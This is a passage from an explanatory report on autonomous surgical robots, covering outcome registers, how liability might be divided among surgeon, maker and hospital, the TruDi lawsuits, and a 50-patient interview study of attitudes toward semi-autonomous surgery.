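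A regulator could learn much more from a register that lists every operation an autonomous robot started, the software version it ran, and the patient's outcome. Surgical robots already record when they start, so counting operations should be relatively easy.

### Who answers for a supervised robot's mistake

When a surgeon controls a robot's every movement, the surgeon is responsible for a careless cut and the manufacturer for a broken instrument. Khanna and colleagues ask whether the manufacturer, the hospital or the surgeon should be responsible for an error once the robot acts by itself, but leave the question open. Regulators have so far relied on the surgeon to limit risk. Lee and colleagues note that surgeons reduce the risk of current Level 2 and 3 robots by reviewing what the robot will do, but doubt that this will be enough for more autonomous robots.

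Their doubt is justified because a supervisor can't always prevent a mistake. If a robot closes its scissors in half a second and an alert surgeon needs a full second to notice the error and press stop, the surgeon will always be too late. Agler lists this among the risks of autonomy, along with clinicians trusting a machine over their own judgement and supervisors losing track of what is happening.

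The fairest way to divide responsibility for harm would be by who could have prevented it. A surgeon who approves a plainly wrong plan or ignores a warning should be held responsible. The maker should be responsible when its robot departs from an approved plan faster than anyone could react, and the hospital when it hasn't trained the team to take over. Courts may not divide responsibility this way. In the US, liability also depends on the FDA route, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that premarket approval shields makers from many state-law claims over a device's safety. Moving autonomous robots into Class III would provide better evidence before they are used on patients, but could make it harder for injured patients to sue the maker.

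The TruDi lawsuits give an idea of the disputes to come. Two patients who had strokes allege that the AI contributed to their injuries. A lawyer for one of them told a judge that the surgeon's records gave no indication that the surgeon knew the carotid artery was close. Acclarent denies the claims and says it distributed the system but did not design or make it. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and the cases were still open when it published its investigation. The surgeon was holding the instruments in these cases. If a robot were holding them, it would be even harder to tell whether a bad decision or bad information caused an injury.

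### What patients say

*Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* (Wu, Varnado and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 50 people who had recently had surgery at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Most (56%) were quite or extremely willing to have an operation in which a robot did some of the work by itself. Only 14% were that willing if the robot controlled decisions that could leave them disabled. Every participant expected the surgeon to be physically present.

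With 50 people, the true share who are generally willing could be anywhere from about 42% to 70%. The estimate may also be too high, because the interviewers began by describing several benefits of such robots. The finding that people expect a surgeon to be present is probably more reliable, since it came up in the reasons participants gave. One woman said she would ride in an autonomous car but didn't want a fully autonomous robot operating on her while she was under anaesthesia. Others feared that surgeons who relied on robots would forget how to finish an operation without them.

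Before agreeing, 98% of participants would want to know how the surgeon would use the robot, 78% would want evidence that such robots work, and 70% would want to know how many times the robot had done the operation. Many asked for its failure and complication rates and did not want to be among its first patients. A surgeon could not always answer these questions from the FDA's records, because 30 of the 49 robots that Lee and colleagues reviewed had no clinical test data.
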